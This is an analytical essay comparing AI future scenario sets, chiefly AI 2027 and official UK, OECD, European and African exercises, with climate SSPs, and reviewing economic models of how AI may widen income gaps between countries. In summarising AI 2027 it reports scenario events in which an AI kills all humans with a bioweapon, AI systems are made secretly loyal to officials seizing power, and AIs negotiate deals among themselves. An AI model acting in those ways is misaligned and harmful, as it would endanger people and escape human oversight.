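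Pachauri and colleagues point out that if a cost-minimising model includes a minimum standard of living, it may protect the poorest regions up to that minimum and then put most of the cuts in regions just above it, while consumption in the richest regions stays high. The minimum might therefore have to be combined with a limit on consumption in the richest regions, or with an explicit rule for dividing the cuts.

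When the European Union's scientific advisers recommended a target for 2040, they used existing scenarios but checked them for feasibility and for fairness to other countries. Because of Europe's past emissions, they advised cutting net emissions by 90 to 95% from the 1990 level, which is deeper than the median of the scenarios, and supporting cuts elsewhere.

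## Who writes AI scenarios and which countries act in them

Many organisations now publish AI scenarios, mostly without coordinating. Five sets differ enough to test whether the criticisms of the SSPs also apply to AI. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The British government's foresight team has published two sets, most recently the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five in *The future of AI*. Karuri-Sebina, Bashir and colleagues (2024) wrote four for their own continent in *The future of AI in Africa*.

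| Set | Who wrote it | Which governments act | War, pandemic or failing institutions | Numbers or probabilities | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Five authors, mostly from American AI and policy circles | United States and China | Arms race, cyberattacks, a coup in China; in one ending an AI kills everyone with a bioweapon | Computing power, research speed and dates; politics mostly in words | Public debate |
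| Government Office for Science | Foresight team in the UK government | Cooperation between nations is one of six uncertainties | Worse conflict is one possibility | Narratives, with trajectories for AI capability | Departments across the UK government used the first set |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Six authors, for the OECD | None, since the subject is the technology | Outside its subject | Four rates of progress, informed by capability indicators | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
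| Centre for Future Generations | European think tank | European states, alongside American and Chinese companies | Major incidents stay rare in at least one scenario | Narratives | Written for policymakers |
| Karuri-Sebina and colleagues | Four young African researchers with senior advisers | None by name; communities, citizens and companies act | Conflict is among the trends but not in the scenario summaries | Narratives only | Planning in an African AI programme |

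### Two governments and a watching world

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project. His co-authors on *AI 2027* were the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an American AI policy group; Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander names a sixth team member, Jonas Vollmer, whose venture capital firm invested early in the AI company Anthropic.

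The SSP designers started with the outcomes they needed and worked backwards, while Kokotajlo's team mostly worked forwards. The team wrote the first few months, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 people. They compare their work to American military exercises about Taiwan. This background helps explain why their story centres on rivalry between states. The SSPs, by contrast, grew out of research on energy, land and population.

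An invented American company, OpenBrain, leads the race by three to nine months. The US President and his officials decide how tightly to control it. China's leaders pool their country's AI research and steal one of OpenBrain's models. Russia tries to steal it too and fails. Britain has an agreement to see new models before OpenBrain deploys them, but it learns nothing because the company counts only public release as deployment. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. But a committee of OpenBrain managers and American officials decides whether to slow down, and in one ending it votes 6–4 to do so. As the rivalry peaks in early 2028, African, Middle Eastern and South American countries watch anxiously and realise that they matter less and less.

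Kokotajlo's team might defend this by arguing that influence will depend on computing power. In the scenario, American companies together have 70% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, and China has 10%. The remaining 20% or so is twice China's share, yet no government outside the two powers uses it to change the course of events. That may be realistic, since this computing power would be scattered across many countries and firms, while China puts nearly all of its share into one project. But a coalition of smaller powers is an obvious possibility. The closest the scenario comes is when some European leaders call for an independent AI effort, which goes nowhere because their capabilities are too weak.

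The omission of Taiwan's government is harder to defend. In the story, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips, and Chinese officials repeatedly consider blockading or invading Taiwan. Yet Taiwan's government makes no decisions before the story splits into its two endings, or in the ending where the race slows down.

Critics say the SSPs leave out war, but AI 2027 includes the threat of it. American and Chinese forces attack each other's computer systems, the Pentagon draws up plans to bomb Chinese data centres, and China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. In the slowdown ending, a treaty averts war. In the race ending, an AI releases a bioweapon that kills all humans, which is far worse than anything in SSP3. One lesson drawn by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, is that the AI race will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender".

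Institutions can also fail in this story, at least in the two leading countries. Kokotajlo's team describe at length how an American official or executive could seize power by making AI systems secretly loyal to them. They leave open whether the committee that controls OpenBrain's AI returns its power to Congress and the public or keeps it for good. In 2030, AI systems help to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party in a bloodless coup, and elections follow. Similar events happen in other, unnamed countries, and governments then join a world federation under "United Nations branding but obvious U.S. control".

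American politics gets much attention, including subpoenas, protests, a primary campaign and a presidential election, while politics in almost every other country gets a sentence or two. The SSP narratives, by contrast, describe institutions in every part of the world, but the SSP numbers that most researchers use contain no political failure anywhere.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, foreign aid and universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, end poverty even in developing countries in 2029. This is more optimistic than anything in the SSPs, where the fastest-growing poor countries need decades to catch up. Even the best future in the West African scenarios includes little money from outside the region. The AI Futures Project's scenario covers the end of poverty in one sentence and does not explain how weak states would reliably pay a basic income.

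The way the team wrote this ending may account for part of the optimism. They finished the race ending first, then looked for the most likely path to a future in which humans stay in control. They found this harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult start. They also say they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending, so it would be unfair to read the American-run federation as their proposal.

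The numbers in the scenario mostly describe technology, such as computing power, how much AI speeds up research and how many copies of a model a company runs. A few are political, such as OpenBrain's net approval rating of −35%, but none gives a country's income or population year by year. Kokotajlo's team also estimated how likely AI milestones were to arrive by particular dates, and thought the pace in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in the story. The main text gives no comparable estimates for a war, a treaty or a coup.

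### Criticism of *AI 2027* and the replies

In Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027*, the reviewer recommends reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as fiction "grown out of the AI labs' intellectual milieu", meant to win readers over to its writers' beliefs about the end of the world as we know it. The reviewer also praises the team's forecasting record. The second reading is close to the criticism of the SSPs that a small group with similar careers took its own surroundings as a guide to everyone's future.

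Kokotajlo answered the related charge that the scenario is "just sci-fi" in an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun. He said that most fiction is meant to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. Alexander made the text more entertaining, but the events remained the team's best guess. The team also deny mixing prediction with recommendation to try to make the story come true, and write that they hope it won't.

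These replies address the writers' motives, but where the writers worked still influences their scenarios, because even honest guesses depend on what the writers know. Someone who spent years at OpenAI probably knows a lot about how an AI company would treat a safety warning, and less about how the government of Kenya or Brazil would respond to mass unemployment. Kokotajlo does have some record on politics. In a 2021 scenario, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he foresaw broad American controls on AI chip exports. But that prediction, too, was about a US government decision concerning its rivalry with China.

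Another weakness comes from the level of detail, which makes a story easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the aim was to make the story as plausible as possible given its level of detail. Kokotajlo's team present the story as one of many possible futures. After some readers took the title as a firm date, the team added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, with median estimates somewhat later.

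The SSP designers reduced this problem by writing five pathways without claiming that any of them was likely. The trade-off is that nobody can grade SSP3 year by year, as readers can with *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If the rest of the story unfolded at that pace, superintelligence would arrive around spring 2029 instead of December 2027. The grade is not evidence about the scenario's politics, because the 2025 chapters contain very little politics, and China's leaders begin their big push only in mid-2026.

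Other writers have responded with their own stories, which the team encouraged by planning prizes for the best ones. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, China invades Taiwan in late 2026 because it cannot get enough advanced chips. The same rivalry leads to war in one story and a treaty in another, depending on how the writer expects Chinese leaders to react to falling behind. A set containing both stories would at least show users that they have to consider both.

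In AI Futures Project's original scenario, a single company dominates the American side. By early 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, so the project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only a month behind. It adds companies but no countries. On the project's blog, one reader asked why other countries would sign a deal that AI systems had arranged between themselves, since they would be suspicious of its terms and of how anyone would enforce it. The question also applies to the original, which has dozens of governments give up their independence without describing the bargaining.

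In July 2026 the team published a policy plan. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), they recommend a deal between all major world powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of one year. A summary of the plan, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, lists a third world war among the dangers of racing and spreading AI widely among the plan's aims. The plan gives other countries a larger part than the story did, at least as signatories, but the team do not present it as a forecast of what those countries would do.

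### The official exercises

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, prepared its first AI scenarios between April and September 2023 by consulting more than 50 experts and reviewing published research. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* presents five scenarios up to 2030 and the findings of a public engagement exercise on how people saw them. Climate researchers have mostly built the SSPs without a similar exercise, although local groups have discussed the pathways in regional projects. The UK exercise, however, tested only British opinion.

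Departments used the first set widely, and the Government Office for Science replaced it in June 2026. The new scenarios are Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The office sorts them by whether progress in AI has slowed, continued or sped up sharply by 2030, and then varies other uncertainties, such as how widely people use AI and how it affects jobs. One of the six uncertainties is how far nations will cooperate, and whether competition over AI and the military use of AI will make conflict worse. Conflict between states is therefore part of the design from the start, unlike in the SSPs.

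The scenarios are a tool for British departments, which affects the questions the office asks, such as how much autonomy "we" will grant AI and whether the British public will trust it. A planner in Accra could borrow the method, but would have to work out afresh what AI does to Ghana's labour market or whether Ghana can buy computing power. The office does not claim to write for anyone else, so this is more a limit on reuse than a fault.

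The short horizon avoids one problem with the SSPs. If a modeller assumes the OECD's 3.2% annual growth for a poor country that continues to grow at its past rate of 0.1%, the projected income is only 13% too high after four years, but the error is enormous by 2100. Scenarios that end in 2030 can therefore ignore income convergence without much harm, but are of little use for studying whether AI helps poor countries catch up.

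The OECD's AI work differs in kind from its GDP projections for the SSPs. Hobbs and colleagues describe four rates of AI progress up to 2030, from stalled to accelerated, using expert views and a trial set of indicators of what AI systems can do. They offer these scenarios as a baseline for later analysis of AI's effects. The scenarios are more like a set of climate warming levels than a set of societies. A researcher could combine "accelerated" AI with any assumption about wars, governments or poor countries, but would have to supply that assumption.

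Separating the rate of AI progress from social and political conditions is useful, as it is for warming and the SSPs, but it is harder to do for AI. Warming responds slowly to politics, whereas export controls or a war over Taiwan could change the rate of AI progress within months. A scenario of accelerated progress probably assumes that chip supply will not be badly disrupted, which is a political assumption even if it is unstated.

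According to the OECD, the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This is the clearest case so far of a set of AI scenarios contributing to an assessment that several governments support, much as the SSPs contributed to AR6. Bengio also recommended *AI 2027*, in a comment that AI Futures Project publishes alongside the story. The same few people often turn up in several places in AI forecasting, as they do in climate modelling.

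### Scenarios written in Europe and Africa

If authorship affects which countries matter in a scenario, European writers should give Europe more to do. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios seem to fit this. In one, investors become reluctant to pay for huge data centres, and European governments see a chance to catch up. They announce projects worth billions of euros, partly funded by private money from the Middle East, and by the end of the year one country's leading company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders. Agreement also grows through the OECD on a voluntary framework for biosecurity (preventing dangerous outbreaks). In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Europe's capabilities stay inadequate and its leaders mainly protest.

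The two stories make different assumptions about the technology, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of nationality. Catching up is easier when the leaders run short of money than when their AI systems do a year's research in a week. Still, Kokotajlo's team and the European writers each chose the technical conditions as well as the politics. The Centre for Future Generations published four other futures alongside this one, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment dry up, to an explosion in AI capability, so its readers can see that Europe's position depends on the scenario.

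The Centre for Future Generations names the SSPs, Shell's energy scenarios and work by RAND, an American research organisation, as models for its AI scenarios. The team learned from RAND's work how to connect advances in AI to specific military and geopolitical events and how to test AI futures against outside shocks. It makes sense that the team didn't rely on the SSPs for this, since they include few such shocks.

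*The future of AI in Africa* comes closest to a test of what writers from the Global South would produce. Iman Bashir, Fisayo Oyewale, Shem Omasire and Gideon Olanrewaju, young researchers from different parts of Africa, worked on it under Geci Karuri-Sebina and held online workshops in late 2022 and one in Dakar. Canadian and Swedish development agencies paid for the project, and the London-based School of International Futures published it. The West African food scenarios also relied on international funding.

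Their four scenarios look about 25 years ahead:

- In "Another Green World?", rural communities run cooperatives and technology hubs and become leaders in innovation.
- In "Centre of the Pendulum", set in 2050, Africans disagree about whether technology should serve communal life or individual freedom, and companies exploit the dispute to sell their products.
- In "Playing the Power Tune", citizens make decisions about data and AI through a system designed like a game.
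- In "From Africa, With Africa and for Africa", African experts build AI on local knowledge and traditions and export it.

No superpower makes any decisions in these summaries, and no one builds superintelligence. Karuri-Sebina and colleagues regard present AI as "narrow", meaning that each system does one kind of task, and expect its first big effects in fields such as farming and medicine. They wrote before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, and "narrow" now looks dated. But their questions about who owns data, who has electricity and whose values AI systems reflect would still be important if AI became much more capable.

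The set is also more hopeful than the region's history would suggest. The researchers list crime, conflict and weak trust in institutions among the trends they studied, but none of the four summaries contains a war or a collapsing state. In the West African food project, participants put conflict into all four scenarios. The two sets probably differ because the projects had different purposes. The food project tested policies against possible futures, while Karuri-Sebina and colleagues describe their work as normative, intended to help bring about an AI future that Africans want. Organisers who want scenarios to include political breakdown evidently have to ask for it, even when the authors are African.

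The set has had small-scale practical use. The School of International Futures' *Envisioning AI futures in Africa* reports that the project produced strategic roadmaps and a timeline of steps from 2024 to 2035 for AI4D, the wider programme on AI in Africa.

The Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria goes further into politics, though its scenarios don't focus on AI. *State Futures in the Global South* centres on how capable and legitimate governments are. It draws on governance indicators and regional consultations, and treats digital disruption as one pressure among several. Its summary, *Under pressure*, notes that authority is passing from states to other organisations, which could make societies more resilient or break them apart further. In *Africa in the World*, the institute also projects income per person and extreme poverty up to 2050 under four global scenarios, and compares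 Africa with South America and South Asia. It concludes that African countries do best by building up their own capacity to act together, whichever future arrives. Neither *AI 2027* nor any of the five SSPs includes that option.

Critics in the Global South have written more about who governs AI than about who writes its scenarios. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Chinasa T. Okolo, a policy specialist at the UN, examines global AI governance and the dominance of large technology companies from the viewpoint of the "Majority World" (the Global South). CIPESA's *India AI Impact Summit* argues that African voices were largely absent from the main sessions of the 2026 summit in India, although the organisers had promised inclusion. Mauritius and Seychelles were the only African countries whose heads of state attended, while Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo sent ministers.

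The closest thing to a criticism of the scenarios themselves comes from Karuri-Sebina and colleagues, who wrote a year before *AI 2027* that research on Africa's AI future must put Africans "at the centre, not the periphery". Nobody from the Global South seems to have critiqued *AI 2027* in as much detail as Kanitkar and Jayaraman critiqued the IPCC's scenarios. One reason may be that the IPCC's scenarios include regional figures for income and energy, which Kanitkar and Jayaraman could recalculate, while *AI 2027* has no such figures.

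### The scenarios against the events of 2026

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, Reuters reported, and the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. These events resemble parts of *AI 2027*, but in that story China's arms control proposals fail in August 2027, and the two countries sign a treaty only in July 2028, after their AI systems have negotiated it. The real governments began talking earlier, when the danger was lower. A dialogue commits neither side to slowing down, so the story could still be right about how hard a binding deal is to reach.

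A few days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Kokotajlo's team imagined much stronger government control by late 2027, with officials on a joint committee that manages OpenBrain and a forced sale of its rivals' computing power. The accord leaves the companies in charge, so it is closer to an earlier chapter of the scenario, in which the President holds back from taking over OpenBrain because his advisers fear harming a valuable industry.

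Both events support the team's choice of main characters. The leaders of two countries and the heads of a few American companies made the decisions, and governments elsewhere learned of them afterwards. That makes *AI 2027* a better guide to who currently has power over AI than a scenario in which every government has equal influence. This does not justify leaving the rest of the world out of a scenario set, because most of the people AI will affect live there.

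Armed conflict involving AI has begun in Ukraine rather than Taiwan. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria, describes an announcement by Ukrainian officials in April 2026 that Russian soldiers had surrendered to an assault by ground robots and drones, with no Ukrainian infantry taking part. In *AI 2027*, Russia mostly fails at spying and watches angrily. A country can use AI in war without leading its development, so smaller powers can cause or suffer more harm than that scenario allows. The institute's title also suggests that AI rivalry may reduce danger, whereas Kokotajlo's team see it as a path towards war.

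### Whether a shared set exists

None of the five sets does for AI what the SSPs do for climate research, and no other set seems to either. The OECD paper comes closest in international standing, and the British scenarios perhaps come closest in regular use, though only inside one government. Other bodies keep producing their own scenarios. For instance, the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) presents four futures for 2030 that combine the pace of AI progress with how well workers are prepared for it.

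The scenario sets overlap most on technology. The British, OECD and European sets all range from a slowdown to rapid acceleration, so an agreed scale of AI progress looks achievable. But what one body calls "accelerated" may correspond to another's "take-off" or to something milder, so studies of job losses that use different sets can't be compared directly. The SSPs were meant to solve this problem for climate.

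Agreement on the politics is much further away. A shared set of scenarios would have to settle whether Europe is a serious competitor, whether Taiwan stays at peace and whether African governments make their own decisions. Existing sets answer these questions differently or leave them out. Some governments might also refuse to endorse a scenario in which their state fails or a foreign power overthrows it. The SSP narratives avoided such disputes partly by describing regions and types of country rather than individual states.

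## How models of AI-driven growth treat poorer countries

AI scenarios contain dates, computing power and research speeds, but hardly any national incomes. Economists who model AI-driven growth do calculate incomes. The GDP projections for the SSPs depend on an equation in which poor countries catch up with rich ones. Some published models of AI-driven growth include a similar equation, others assume that poor countries gain less, and others leave countries out.

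### One economy for the whole world

In *GATE* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI presents an "integrated assessment model" of AI automation. Where climate IAMs link the economy to energy and emissions, GATE links it to AI, in three steps:

1. Spending on chips, data centres and research produces "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. Effective compute determines what share of work tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each.
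3. Human workers, digital workers and capital produce output, and some of that output pays for more AI.

With the default settings, the output equation is

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Here Y is total output, A is a fixed level of productivity, K is capital, and T combines the work done on all tasks. The tasks complement each other, so unlimited labour on some of them raises output only until the others limit it. If AI did unlimited work on a third of the tasks and the workers it replaced left the workforce, output would rise by 50% before any extra investment in capital. If those workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would almost double.

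The simulation starts with a world output of $110 trillion and 3.6 billion workers. A single imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the consumption of one representative household. The model has no variable for the location of workers or chips, and everyone consumes the same amount, so income gaps between countries can't appear. By default, displaced workers can switch freely to any other task, so a call-centre worker in Manila could in effect become an electrician in Munich.

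Epoch AI acknowledges many simplifications in its model, including the lack of barriers to moving between places. But it doesn't mention income differences between countries in either its discussion of limitations or its plans for future versions. Differences between countries affect only the model's default rate of population growth. Epoch AI set that default by weighting growth rates of about 0.1% in high-income countries, 1% in middle-income ones and 3% in low-income ones by income per person, so the fast growth in poor countries has little effect on it.

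GATE therefore assumes neither convergence nor divergence, which is reasonable for studying how fast world output could grow. But a researcher who wants to estimate Ghana's income from GATE has to use some other rule to divide world output among countries. The SSPs are an obvious source of national shares, and using them would add their assumption that poor countries catch up.

Running the output equation separately for a rich and a poor economy can reveal a widening gap that the single total hides. Suppose AI does unlimited work on a third of tasks in the rich economy and a sixth in the poor one, where more of the work is manual, and displaced workers leave the workforce in both. Output rises by 50% in the rich economy and 20% in the poor one, so the ratio of rich to poor output grows by a quarter.

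### Regions with different gains

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, split the world into regions and estimate how much AI raises each region's productivity over ten years:

gain in region = benchmark gain × (P × E in region) / (P × E in benchmark country) × access

P is preparedness, an IMF index that covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. E is exposure, the share of jobs in occupations that overlap heavily with what AI can do. Access is 1 if a region can get all the AI technology it wants. The benchmark gain is highly uncertain, so Cerutti and colleagues used a low and a high value, which raise US productivity by 1.5% and 4.3% over the decade. They then put the regional gains into a model of trade, investment and prices, with these results:

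| Region | Preparedness | Exposure outside traded sectors | GDP gain after 10 years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 0.67 | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 0.56 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 0.60 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 0.64 | 0.43 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 0.46 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
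| Emerging economies in Asia, and Russia | 0.50 | 0.41 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 0.47 | 2.7% | 0.9% |

This model gives poor countries smaller gains because they are less prepared for AI and fewer of their jobs overlap with it, whereas the SSP equation gives them faster growth because they are poor. The gap in gains between rich and poor countries is therefore largely an input to the model, though the model's trade and investment links seem to narrow it. Multiplying preparedness by exposure gives low-income countries 18 to 39% of the US productivity gain, depending on the sector, but their GDP rises by half as much as US GDP.

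The extra divergence is also small compared with the convergence in the SSPs. In the high case, AI adds about a quarter of a percentage point more to yearly growth in the United States than in low-income countries. In the Potsdam version of SSP3, one of the least optimistic projections, low-income regions grow a full percentage point faster than high-income ones. If both were right, AI would slow convergence but not stop it. Cerutti and colleagues measure each gain against a path without the AI boost, so their results do not show whether poor countries were converging on that path.

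They also ran two variations. In the first, low-income countries and emerging economies other than China have half the access to AI, for instance because of export controls on chips. Their GDP gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the US gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. In the second, preparedness in these regions rises to the level of the best-prepared country in each group, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

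Preparedness does not fall in any of these scenarios, much as governance scores never collapse in SSP3. The index also seems to reflect war poorly. Ukraine scores 0.51, slightly above India at 0.49, and Myanmar, where civil war followed the 2021 coup, has the same score as Laos. The low-income group has eight countries, including Bangladesh and Nigeria. Congo, Niger and Afghanistan are in a residual group that gets the low-income scores and whose GDP rises by just 2.2% in the high case.

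Every region gains in these results, but Cerutti and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Alonso and colleagues in which advances in robotics could shrink the GDP of developing countries, especially if robots replace unskilled workers. The IMF model has no unemployment and no foreign ownership of firms, so it leaves out job losses and any profits that American shareholders might earn from AI businesses in Lagos or Jakarta.

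*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, covers short-run growth in 56 economies and 16 industries. It uses the same IMF index and measures each industry's exposure to AI with US data, so it assigns a shop in Lima the same exposure as one in Chicago. If the two models agree that poorer countries gain less, that is partly because they share an index.

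### The UN's warning of divergence

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) published a report on the same question, *The Next Great Divergence*, in December 2025. The title refers to the nineteenth century, when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest. UNDP's press release, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), states that many lower-income countries have gradually narrowed the gap with richer ones over the past half-century, and that without deliberate policy AI could undo this.

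In the slide presentation *The Next Great Divergence*, Philip Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, distinguishes a capability gap from a vulnerability gap. The capability gap means that rich countries use AI to improve health, output and public services sooner, while the vulnerability gap leaves poorer countries with less protection when something goes wrong. Vietnam and the Philippines, for example, could lose jobs in exposed industries without the money to retrain people. Governments with weak regulators may also come to depend on foreign AI systems that they cannot audit.

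The slides cover institutions more fully than the IMF equation does, but mostly in words. They compare countries' readiness, incomes and internet access but do not simulate national incomes, so they do not estimate how far incomes might diverge.

Where UNDP gives growth figures, they are far higher than the IMF's. It estimates that AI could add around 2 percentage points to yearly growth in Asia and the Pacific, or more than 20% over a decade. The IMF's high case adds 3.5% over a decade in China and 3.0% in a group made up of Asia's other emerging economies and Russia. The regions don't match exactly, but that can't explain a sixfold difference. Researchers evidently disagree more about the size of AI's effect than about who will benefit most.

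### A follower 20 years behind the leader

In the IMF's high case, AI adds about half a percentage point a year to US growth. GATE can simulate much larger increases in growth, but only for the world as a whole. So neither model shows what very fast growth would do to gaps between countries.

The following numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. A follower country always has the income that the leader had 20 years earlier. If both grow at a rate g, compounded continuously, then

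follower's income / leader's income = e^(−20g)

When the follower is 20 years behind the leader and both grow at the same rate, the follower has 67% of the leader's income at 2% growth but only 14% at 10%. The gap is wider at 10% because incomes rise much more in 20 years.

Suppose the leader has an income of $80,000 per person, the follower has $54,000, and the leader's growth jumps from 2% to 10%. The follower keeps growing at 2% for the next 20 years, because it is repeating the leader's growth from before the jump. By the end, the follower has $80,000 per person and the leader has $591,000. People in the follower country are about 50% richer, but the gap has grown from $26,000 to $511,000. After that, the follower also grows at 10%, and its income per person stays at 14% of the leader's.

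A lag of 20 years is short compared with how far poor countries trail rich ones. In the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios, North America's average income in 2020 was 18 times that of Sub-Saharan Africa. At 2% annual growth, that ratio corresponds to a lag of about 145 years.

A fixed lag is only one way to model how technology spreads. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), a paper on a growth model for single countries, includes an optional equation for a country that imports its AI:

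yearly change in A = ρ × T × (Ã − A)

A is how effective AI is in that country, Ã is the best level in the world, ρ is the speed of diffusion, and T stands for trade openness or the ability to absorb technology. Each year the country closes a fixed share of the gap. If incomes followed the same rule, with the leader's income growing at rate g and the follower closing a share k of the gap each year, the follower's income would settle at k / (k + g) of the leader's. The table compares this rule, using a k of 4%, to the fixed lag.

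| Leader's growth | Follower's income, 20-year lag | Follower's income, closing 4% of the gap a year | Lag needed to stay at 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 67% | 20 years |
| 5% | 37% | 44% | 8 years |
| 10% | 14% | 29% | 4 years |

The gap widens under both rules, but it widens less when the follower keeps closing part of it. To stay at 67% of the leader's level when the leader grows by 10% a year, the follower would have to adopt new technology five times as fast.

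In the SSP growth equation, by contrast, every country immediately gets the full growth from advancing technology, g. If a modeller adapted the SSP projections to AI by raising g from 2% to 10%, Congo's projected growth would rise by 8 percentage points from the first year, and the ratio between rich and poor incomes would shrink just as fast as before. The assumption that every country benefits at once causes little error while the technological frontier advances slowly, but it becomes very optimistic if AI speeds up that advance, unless AI reaches poor countries almost immediately.

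### How unevenly people use AI

According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. Those countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so roughly one person in eight uses AI there, compared with one in four elsewhere. In some high-income countries, two out of three people use AI tools, while in many low-income countries the share is close to 5%.

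The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) measures how much people in each country use Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Use per person rises strongly with income. Singapore uses Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict, and Canada 2.9 times. In countries with little use, a larger share of it goes to coding, and users more often hand over whole tasks instead of working through them with Claude. People in countries with heavy use apply it to a wider range of subjects. These figures cover only one company's product, so they may reveal little about AI use in countries where people mainly use other models. Anthropic's researchers suggest that if AI raises productivity more where people use it more, it could reverse the convergence between poorer and richer countries in recent decades.

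Access to computing power is a separate source of inequality. Cerutti and colleagues describe how China, and the United States together with its partners, have the chip manufacturing, large data centres and data needed for leading research, while many poorer countries have little access to advanced processors or large computing clusters. A country without its own data centres can still use AI over the internet, but the owners of the hardware, or their governments, can raise the price or cut off the service.

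### Whether AI could spread faster than earlier technologies

Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use an AI model built elsewhere, whereas electricity needed a grid and factories needed machines. Some developers also release models openly for others to run and adapt. Cerutti and colleagues mention DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reportedly built an advanced model with less computing power and less powerful chips than its rivals. They also discuss M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending and saving money by mobile phone. It reached rural areas without bank branches, and Kenya skipped a stage that richer countries had gone through. The IMF paper's list of countries omits Kenya, so the model puts it in the residual group with low preparedness.

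The number of users supports this view, since few technologies have reached 1.2 billion people in three years. But a technology can arrive early and still do little for incomes. Schellekens cites the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that over the past two centuries new technologies took less and less time to reach poor countries, with delays shrinking towards those in rich ones, while the gap in how intensively people used them grew. AI could follow the same pattern. In Asia and the Pacific, only one in four city dwellers and fewer than one in five rural people can use basic spreadsheet functions. UNDP also reports that women in South Asia are up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone.

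Cheap access alone would not remove the gap in the IMF model either, because its main scenarios already assume that every region can get all the AI it wants.

Access to AI may also not stay cheap. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a typical Latin American economy in which about half of workers have informal jobs, without contracts or social insurance. AI in this economy is imported capital, so its cost depends on international prices. Unlike GATE, the model allows workers to move into informal jobs. A displaced worker might start selling food on the street, for example, rather than become unemployed or move into the better-paid work that GATE's free movement between tasks implies.

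A better argument for fast catch-up is that the IMF measures exposure by the jobs a country has now. A district with no doctors has no doctors' jobs for AI to affect, so it counts as barely exposed, although a tool that screens patients for disease might help more there than in a city full of specialists. Schellekens lists such tools among AI's possible benefits, along with AI tutors and apps that diagnose crop pests. If they work well in places with few professionals, poor countries could gain more than the exposure figures suggest, and better schooling could in time raise their preparedness. Testing this would require measuring health, learning and harvests where people use the tools, not just counting users.
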